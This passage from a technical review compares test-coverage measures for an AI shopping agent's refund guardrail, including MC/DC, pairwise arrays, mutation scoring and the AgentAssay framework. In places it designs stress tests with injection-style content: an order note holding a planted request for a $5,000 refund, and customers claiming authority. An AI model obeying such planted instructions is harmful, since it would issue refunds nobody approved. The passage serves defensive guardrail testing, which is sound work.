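The studies so far start from a given set of rules, inputs or code. Tufano, McClure and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts*, examined cases where the specification may omit the relevant rule. They collected 90 bugs that people had reported and developers had fixed in Google's production software. For each bug, they gave a coding agent the corrected program with its tests removed and no information about the bug. One version of the agent wrote tests directly, while the other first wrote a structured English specification of what each function requires and guarantees. A bug counted as detected if at least one of the agent's tests failed on the faulty program.

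With five runs per bug, the agent that wrote a specification detected 63.2% of the bugs, 9.8 percentage points more than the other agent. Its branch coverage was only 2.5 points higher. The two measures have different scales, but a team that looked only at branch coverage could easily have dismissed the improvement as minor.

The tests detected the bug in 54.9% of cases when the specification contained the rule that the bug had broken, and in 19.4% when it did not. Missing rules probably don't explain the whole difference, since a bug that breaks an obvious rule is also easier to test for, and that rule is more likely to be in the specification.

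The shop's list of constraints has the same weakness, since it omits the rule against refunding an order twice. The comparison is limited, though, because the bugs came from ordinary programs and the agent could work from the corrected code, which someone testing a faulty guardrail would not have.

### AgentAssay's claim about agents

Bhardwaj makes a similar claim about agents in his report on AgentAssay. He proposes that if one suite scores at least as high as another on all five of his measures (tools, decision paths, states, boundaries and models), it should detect at least as many distinct faults on average, "under mild regularity conditions on the fault distribution".

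This claim depends on assumptions about faults. If each fault affects a single tool, any test that uses the tool reveals it, and faults are equally likely in every tool, then a suite that uses more tools will detect more faults on average. But real faults may not meet these conditions. A single attempt to refund $350 without approval would reveal a deleted approval rule, while the earlier $20 conversation would miss it, even though it used all four tools and had higher tool coverage.

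A more basic problem is that adding a test can lower path coverage as AgentAssay calculates it. In the earlier example, a session that took a new path lowered estimated coverage from 67% to 61%. Suppose that session reached no new tool, boundary, model or type of state. The smaller suite then scores at least as high on all five measures, so the proposition predicts that it will detect at least as many faults. But the larger suite contains the same tests plus the extra session, so the prediction can be right only if that session never detects a fault the other tests miss.

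Bhardwaj writes that his experiments confirm the proposition, but the results he cites do not test it. They cover 5,250 runs with five models on shopping, customer-support and programming tasks. The models differed by a factor of 5.3 in how much text they produced and by a factor of 21 in response time, and AgentAssay recorded a complete trace of every run. This shows that the software works and that models behave differently, but the results include no fault counts and no comparison between suites with high and low coverage. His experiments with deliberately introduced faults were still in preparation, so the claim remains an assumption. He also describes the link between code coverage and fault detection as well established in traditional software, which overlooks the dispute about suite size.

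None of the experiments described here, including Bhardwaj's, compares coverage of an agent guardrail's rules with its failures. The access-control results are the closest evidence for guardrails with exact rules, but they don't extend to a classifier that reads free text.

The shop could run a small experiment. Its engineers would plant perhaps 100 faults in copies of the guardrail, including deleted rules, wrong limits, added permissions and mistakes in the session record. They would then build many suites of 20 scripted calls that differ in rule coverage, and count the faults each suite detects. The experiment could run quickly because the calls don't need a language model. It would show whether coverage predicts detection of the planted faults, though real mistakes may be of other kinds.

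### Meeting a target with tests that add little

An obligation counts as covered once any test meets it, however uninformative that test is. Someone under pressure to reach 100% will therefore tend to choose the easiest test for each obligation. Under requirements coverage, for example, a team could add fifty rules about proposed refunds to the specification and cover them all with a single test in which a customer says hello, because no refund is proposed.

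Stricter measures leave fewer easy ways to meet an obligation. Antecedent coverage rules out the greeting, and MC/DC rules out the pair of tests that missed all six mistakes in the refund rule. A team can still weaken these measures by hiding conditions inside a named value or splitting a decision into parts. Settling the form of the rules before anyone starts writing tests helps prevent this.

The order of work also matters. If testers write tests from the policy first and calculate coverage afterwards, they can use each gap to ask what they overlooked. Whalen and colleagues similarly distinguish using a measure to guide test writing from using it to prove that the tests are adequate. A weak measure can be a good guide for someone who knows the system, but the coverage figure alone doesn't show that anyone used the measure that way.

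They also suggest, as a minimum standard, that a suite that meets a useful coverage measure should detect more faults than a random suite of similar size. The shop can apply this standard by generating random refund calls and taking the expected decision for each from the policy. If the random calls detect as many planted faults as the team's suite, the coverage figure is not evidence that the team chose its tests well.

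The test writers shouldn't see the planted faults, or they may write tests specifically for them. Someone else on the team can prepare the faults and run the comparison after each round of new tests. If coverage rises from 80% to 100% and the number of detected faults stays the same, either the new tests add little or the planted faults are in parts the new tests don't exercise. Examining the undetected faults will usually show which.

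## Can the measures be combined?

A test suite can satisfy one coverage measure and score badly on another, so a team may want to use several together. The refund rule is small enough to show exactly what each measure misses and how many extra tests it takes to satisfy two at once.

### Three suites and three faults

The MC/DC suite derived earlier consists of 101, 001, 111 and 000. The digits show, in order, whether the refund is over $200 (A), whether a manager approved it (M) and whether the customer is verified (V). One pairwise array consists of 000, 011, 101 and 110, and the other of 001, 010, 100 and 111. All three suites have four tests, so any difference between them isn't due to size.

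A fair way to compare them is cross-scoring, which means building a suite for one measure and scoring it by another. Abdurazik, Ammann and colleagues (2000), in *Evaluation of Three Specification-based Testing Criteria*, used it on a car's cruise control, with one criterion for conditions, one for successive steps and one for faults planted in the specification. A model checker both generated and scored the tests, which kept the researchers' own preferences out of the choice. The refund suites score as follows:

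| Suite | Value pairs covered | Conditions shown to matter (unique-cause) | Conditions shown to matter (masking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC/DC suite | 9 of 12 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Array 000, 011, 101, 110 | 12 of 12 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Array 001, 010, 100, 111 | 12 of 12 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The MC/DC suite doesn't test a small approved refund, a large refund for an unverified customer, or an approved refund for an unverified customer. The arrays score zero under unique-cause MC/DC because any two tests in the same array differ in two conditions. Under masking MC/DC, each array shows that the identity check affects the outcome. In the first array, the guardrail allows 011 and denies 000. The approval also changes between these tests, but it has no effect on a small refund.

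Pairwise suites often fall short on MC/DC. In *A Review of Pair-wise Testing*, Sanchez (2016) describes an experiment by Vilkomir and Anderson in which pairwise suites reached 67.1% MC/DC on average and random suites reached 62.5%.

Now suppose a programmer makes one of three mistakes:

| Fault | Rows where the decision changes | MC/DC suite | Array 000, 011, 101, 110 | Array 001, 010, 100, 111 |
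|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval overrides the identity check | 010, 110 | missed | found by 110 | found by 010 |
| Approval is ignored, so the guardrail denies every large refund | 111 | found by 111 | missed | found by 111 |
| The amount limit is missing, so large refunds need no approval | 101 | found by 101 | found by 101 | missed |

Each suite misses a different fault. If the MC/DC suite had included 110 instead of 000, it would have found all three faults with the same MC/DC score.

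Adding 010 and 110 to the MC/DC suite covers the three missing pairs. The resulting six tests meet both criteria and find all three faults. If the team accepts masking, five tests are enough: 001, 010, 100, 101 and 111. Here 001 and 010 together show that the identity check matters.

Neither combined suite finds every fault. The six tests miss a guardrail that denies a refund only when the refund breaks exactly one of the two rules, because only 100 reveals that fault. The five tests include 100 but miss a guardrail that waives the identity check only for large approved refunds, a fault that only 110 reveals. The shop can run all eight rows, but a rule with ten conditions has 1,024 rows. If each condition appears once in that rule, 11 tests can meet unique-cause MC/DC and six can cover every pair, so meeting both takes at most 17 tests.

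### Packing different obligations into few tests

Choosing extra tests by hand becomes impractical when a policy has dozens of obligations of different kinds. *Flexible Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, by Mercan, Javeed and Yilmaz, describes a program that chooses them. The tester writes each obligation as a logical constraint, whichever measure it came from. The program groups constraints that a single test can satisfy, and a solver finds one test for each group.

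For the refund rule, one test can satisfy both the MC/DC case "large, not approved and verified" and the pair "large and verified" from pairwise coverage. The pair "approved and not verified" contradicts the MC/DC case, so it goes into another group.

Mercan and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a program that has six on-off options. A pairwise array of seven tests missed one outcome of a decision because it needed two particular options on and two others off. Covering every combination of those four options would take at least 16 tests, but their method reached all eight decision outcomes with three tests.

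Three studies evaluated the method, none of them on AI agents. They covered decisions in code, the order of events, and the combinations that occur most often in use. Twenty students then tried to write small versions of the three problems as constraints. All succeeded with the code and usage problems, but only ten produced a correct and reusable version of the order problem. A team that combines measures for an agent should therefore check its order constraints most carefully.

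The method's flexibility also makes it slower. For one large set of options, it took about nine hours to build an ordinary pairwise array, while ACTS, NIST's covering-array tool, took 100 seconds. Mercan and colleagues see little value in using their method where an ordinary tool is enough.

### Scoring a suite against the specification

Another way to combine measures is to convert everything the specification requires into planted faults. In *A Specification-Based Coverage Metric to Evaluate Test Sets*, Ammann and Black (1999) do this with a model checker and mutation. They start from a specification written as a state machine and restate each transition as a temporal logic formula. For the shop, one formula might be "if an identity check fails, the customer is unverified at the next step".

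They then make mutants of the formulas. One mutant might be "if an identity check fails, the customer is verified at the next step". Each test becomes a tiny state machine that can follow only that test's steps, and the model checker looks for mutated formulas that are false in it. A session with a failed check contradicts the mutant and so detects it. A session with no failed check doesn't, because the formula's "if" part never comes true. The score is

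specification coverage = mutants detected ÷ mutants that some test could detect

Conditions and steps are now measured against the same total, since some mutants change a condition and others change what happens next. Calculating the score also doesn't require program code, so a team can do it for any test suite before the guardrail exists.

Their example was a safety system that switches on when water pressure is too low, unless it has been overridden. Four tests covered all 16 items in the tables that describe the system, which gives 100% by that measure. Ammann and Black then scored the same four tests against three increasingly explicit versions of the specification:

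| Version of the specification | Detectable mutants | Detected by the four tests |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions restated as formulas | 121 | 108 (89.3%) |
| Default cases also made explicit | 388 | 301 (77.6%) |
| Limits on which inputs can change together also included | 824 | 577 (70.0%) |

The score fell by 19 percentage points because the denominator included more of the specification, although the tests and the system had not changed. A suite of 36 generated tests detected all 824 mutants, and removing the redundant tests left 18 that still detected them all.

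Duplicate mutants can distort this score badly. Ammann and Black give an extreme case with 100 mutants, one of which has 200 extra copies. A suite that detects the other 99 scores 99 out of 300, or 33%, while a suite that detects only the duplicated mutant scores 67%. Their experiment didn't remove duplicates, and it covered one small system. For an agent, the score also can't be used to detect a lack of tests in Spanish if the specification never mentions language, because no mutant would involve language.

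A covering array lists combinations of input values but not the correct results, so the tester has to get those from the specification. Kuhn and Okun (2006), in *Pseudo-Exhaustive Testing for Software*, do this with a model checker. The tester takes a combination of values and claims that a certain result never follows it. If the claim is false, the model checker returns a counterexample, which is a complete test with its expected result.

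Asking about every possible result also improves the choice of tests. For the pair "large and verified", the claim that the guardrail never denies such a refund produces test 101, and the claim that it never allows one produces test 111. Each pairwise array contained only one of these tests, so each missed a fault. Doing this for all 12 pairs requires seven of the eight rows, all except 100.

Kuhn and Okun tried the method on a module of TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, with 12 inputs and 230,400 possible combinations. After they set aside duplicate and harmless versions, 38 planted faults remained:

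| Combinations covered | Tests | Faults detected by that suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2-way | 156 | 20 (53%) |
| 3-way | 461 | 28 (74%) |
| 4-way | 1,450 | 34 (89%) |
| 5-way | 4,309 | 36 (95%) |
| 6-way | 11,094 | 37 (97%) |

The paper reports 100% detection for the 5-way and 6-way levels, but that figure includes faults that only the smaller suites found. The 5-way suite itself missed two of these faults, and the 6-way suite missed one. The model checker assigns arbitrary values to any inputs that a combination doesn't specify, so a larger suite doesn't necessarily contain the smaller one's tests. A team that moves to a higher level should therefore keep its old tests.

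*Rule Based Systems and the Intersection of Formal Methods and Testing*, a presentation by researchers at NIST and the University of Texas at Arlington, starts from rules that grant or deny access and groups attributes by how they depend on one another before building covering arrays. In the refund policy, the amount, approval and identity check would form one group. Okun, Black and Yesha address faults that change an intermediate value without changing the output in *Testing with Model Checker*. Such faults can happen when a programmer splits the refund rule into two lines. Their two methods select tests that carry the fault through to a visible result, and they report that both work better than mutating restated transitions alone.

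### A procedure for an agent

These pieces suggest a way to test a guarded agent that uses each measure where it works best. Here a "seed" is a test case that fixes only the facts a rule depends on.

1. **Derive the obligations.** The team settles the wording of each rule, then lists the conditions, event orders, record updates and lookup errors that need a test.
2. **Choose the seeds.** MC/DC supplies cases for rules about a single call, and unique first cause (UFC) coverage supplies cases for rules about order. A script sends each seed to the guardrail as a constructed call or sequence of calls.
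3. **Vary the context.** A covering array combines things that should not affect the decision, such as language and session length. Each combination turns a seed into a different conversation with the real agent.
4. **Repeat the runs that depend on a model.** The number depends on the failure rate the team wants to rule out.
5. **Plant faults.** The team changes rules, session records and harness code, and checks that at least one test fails for each change.

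Seeds should include actions the guardrail must allow. Ammann, Ding and Xu distinguish "failing tests", in which the system must reject a dangerous action, from "passing tests", in which it must accept a safe action even though a plausible dangerous one is also present. For the shop, a passing test could be an approved $350 refund on an order whose notes contain a planted request for $5,000. A guardrail that blocks the refund because of the planted request would fail this test.

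Starting with the seeds prevents the failure in the two arrays, which both had full pairwise coverage but lacked a case the approval rule needs. The covering array then varies what the seeds hold constant. The planted faults should test both parts. Deleting a rule shows whether the seeds work, and making the harness lose the record of a failed identity check in long sessions shows whether the contexts do. If the tests miss the second fault, adding truth-table rows won't help.

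Putting several seeds into one conversation can save money, but one wrong decision can invalidate the later results. For example, a customer could fail the identity check, ask for a refund, pass the check and ask again. If the guardrail wrongly allows the first refund, the second request is for an order that has already been refunded, and its result no longer shows what the tester intended.

### What it costs to vary the context

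Suppose the shop uses the six refund tests as seeds and varies four context factors: language (English or Spanish), session length (short or long), source of the instruction (the customer or an order note) and manner of asking (calm, urgent or claiming authority). These factors combine into 24 contexts, but six well-chosen contexts cover every pair of values from different factors.

The shop can run each seed in every context, or spread the contexts over the seeds by treating the seed as a fifth factor and building one pairwise array. The last column below counts combinations of one seed with two context values, of which there are 180. One example is an unverified $50 refund in a long Spanish session.

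| Plan | Conversations | Combinations of a seed with two context values |
|---|---|---|
| Every seed in all 24 contexts | 144 | 180 (100%) |
| Every seed in the six pairwise contexts | 36 | 180 (100%) |
| Contexts spread over seeds with one pairwise array | 18 | at most 108 (60%) |
| Each seed in a single context | 6 | 36 (20%) |

The 18-conversation plan pairs every seed with each language and with each session length, but it may never try a particular seed in a long Spanish session. Suppose the harness summarises long sessions to save space, and its Spanish summaries turn "verification attempted" into "verified". Only an unverified customer in a long Spanish session would expose the fault. The pairwise array contains long Spanish sessions, but the customers in them might all be verified, so the tests could miss it.

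The 36-conversation plan would expose this fault. It could still miss a fault that needs a particular seed and three particular context values, for example if the summary goes wrong only when the instruction also comes from an order note. Only the 144-conversation plan is certain to include every such case.

A compromise is to cover every combination of seed, language and session length, and everything else in pairs. That takes 24 conversations. It makes sense here because the team already knows that shortening a long session can damage the record of the identity check.

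Repeated runs change the comparison. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5% for all six seeds, the shop needs 94 clean runs of each seed, or 564 in total. It can spread those runs across the six contexts without adding any. Raising the number to 96 gives each seed 16 runs in each context. But the 5% bound then applies to the mixture of contexts. For a seed in any one context, 16 clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 17%. Separate 5% bounds for all 36 combinations of seed and context would take 129 clean runs per combination, or 4,644 in total.

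With a large factor model, even a pairwise array can require too many tests. In Mercan and colleagues' usage study, ordinary pairwise coverage of the configurations needed 86,241 tests, while covering only the most common values and pairs, with a 95% usage cutoff, needed about 246. A shop could use its session logs to choose ordinary contexts in the same way. It should add hostile contexts separately, since the logs may not contain them.

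### One score or a profile?

The simplest way to combine coverage measures is to put all their obligations in one list, but the largest group then dominates the result. The refund rule has three conditions and 12 value pairs, or 15 obligations. The MC/DC suite covers 12 of them (80%), while each pairwise array covers 13 (87%) if masking counts. The arrays score higher only because there are four times as many pairs as conditions. Averaging the percentages for conditions and pairs instead reverses the order, with 88% for the MC/DC suite and 67% for each array.

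AgentAssay, the framework with five measures of an agent's behaviour, merges them with a geometric mean:

overall coverage = (tool × path × state × boundary × model)^(1/5)

Bhardwaj chose the geometric mean because it penalises imbalance. If a suite scores 100% on four measures and 0% on the fifth, the ordinary average is 80% but the geometric mean is 0%. Teams can also weight each measure by its importance.

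A single score is useful because a team can plot it over time and compare it with a fixed minimum before each release. Agreeing on the formula in advance also stops people from quoting whichever of the five figures looks best. The geometric mean is a better choice than the ordinary average if the main worry is that a team will completely neglect one measure.

It still hides where the gaps are. Suppose a policy has 25 obligations of each of three kinds:

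| Suite | Rule conditions | Event orders | Value combinations | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 25 of 25 (100%) | 9 of 25 (36%) | 15 of 25 (60%) | 60% |
| Y | 9 of 25 (36%) | 25 of 25 (100%) | 15 of 25 (60%) | 60% |

Suite X could miss a guardrail that accepts an identity check completed after the refund, while Suite Y could miss one that ignores the manager's approval. Their ordinary averages are equal too, at 65%, so using those instead doesn't separate the suites. Unequal weights would, but the ranking would then depend on the weights the team chose.

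AgentAssay's overall score is also hard to interpret near the top of its range. A suite that finds exactly the expected number of states scores only 63% on the state measure, so its overall score is 91% even if it scores 100% on the other four measures. Bhardwaj's own algorithm uses the separate scores to choose the next test, which it aims at whichever measure is furthest below its target.

Dantas and colleagues argue in their August 2026 survey that no single number should replace a set of different measures. They keep representational coverage, safe success rate and delay separate, and compare systems by Pareto dominance. System A dominates system B if A is no worse on any measure and better on at least one. They point to precision and recall, two measures of a classifier's accuracy that researchers still report separately even though a standard formula, F1, combines them.

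These figures describe guarded agents, but test suites can be compared the same way. Neither the MC/DC suite nor a pairwise array dominates the other, because each is better on one measure. The six-test suite dominates all three if only coverage counts, but not if the number of tests is added as a third figure, because it has two more tests. The more figures a team compares, the less often one suite dominates another, so Pareto dominance may leave the team with several candidates.

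A suite that dominates another in coverage doesn't necessarily find more faults either. Under masking, the five-test suite dominates the six-test suite because it has the same coverage with one fewer test. But only the six-test suite finds the guardrail that waives the identity check for large approved refunds.

For a guardrail, a profile with a minimum for each figure seems the better choice. Dantas and colleagues propose such minimums for choosing between systems, and they also suit a release decision. The shop could require full MC/DC for its exact rules, along with tests of every listed event order and every pair of context values. A release passes only if it meets every minimum, so the team gets a clear answer and a high figure can't make up for a low one. If the team also wants a single score for a chart, it should show that score next to the figures it came from.

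### How close do existing measures come?

A combined measure for agent guardrails would need to count rule conditions, event orders and value combinations. The methods above each supply part of it:

| Work | Rule conditions | Order of events | Value combinations | Tried on AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhardwaj | no | partly: paths of actions and tools, without arguments or results | no | yes |
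| Ammann and Black | yes, through mutants | yes, through mutants | no | no |
| Kuhn and Okun | partly: each possible result for a combination | described but not tested | yes | no |
| Mercan and colleagues | partly: outcomes of decisions | yes | yes | no |

AgentAssay is the closest work in subject because it measures real agents and reports five kinds of coverage together, but none of the five counts policy rules. Mercan and colleagues used the closest method, handling decisions, order and combinations with the same program, but they never put all three into one suite.

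Their approach would need a change to work for live agents. It marks an obligation as covered when the planned test satisfies the constraint. That is reasonable when the tester controls the program's inputs, but in a conversation the agent may decline before it proposes the call. The shop could use the constraints to plan its tests, then check the constraints again on the recorded traces and count only the obligations that the agent's attempted calls met.
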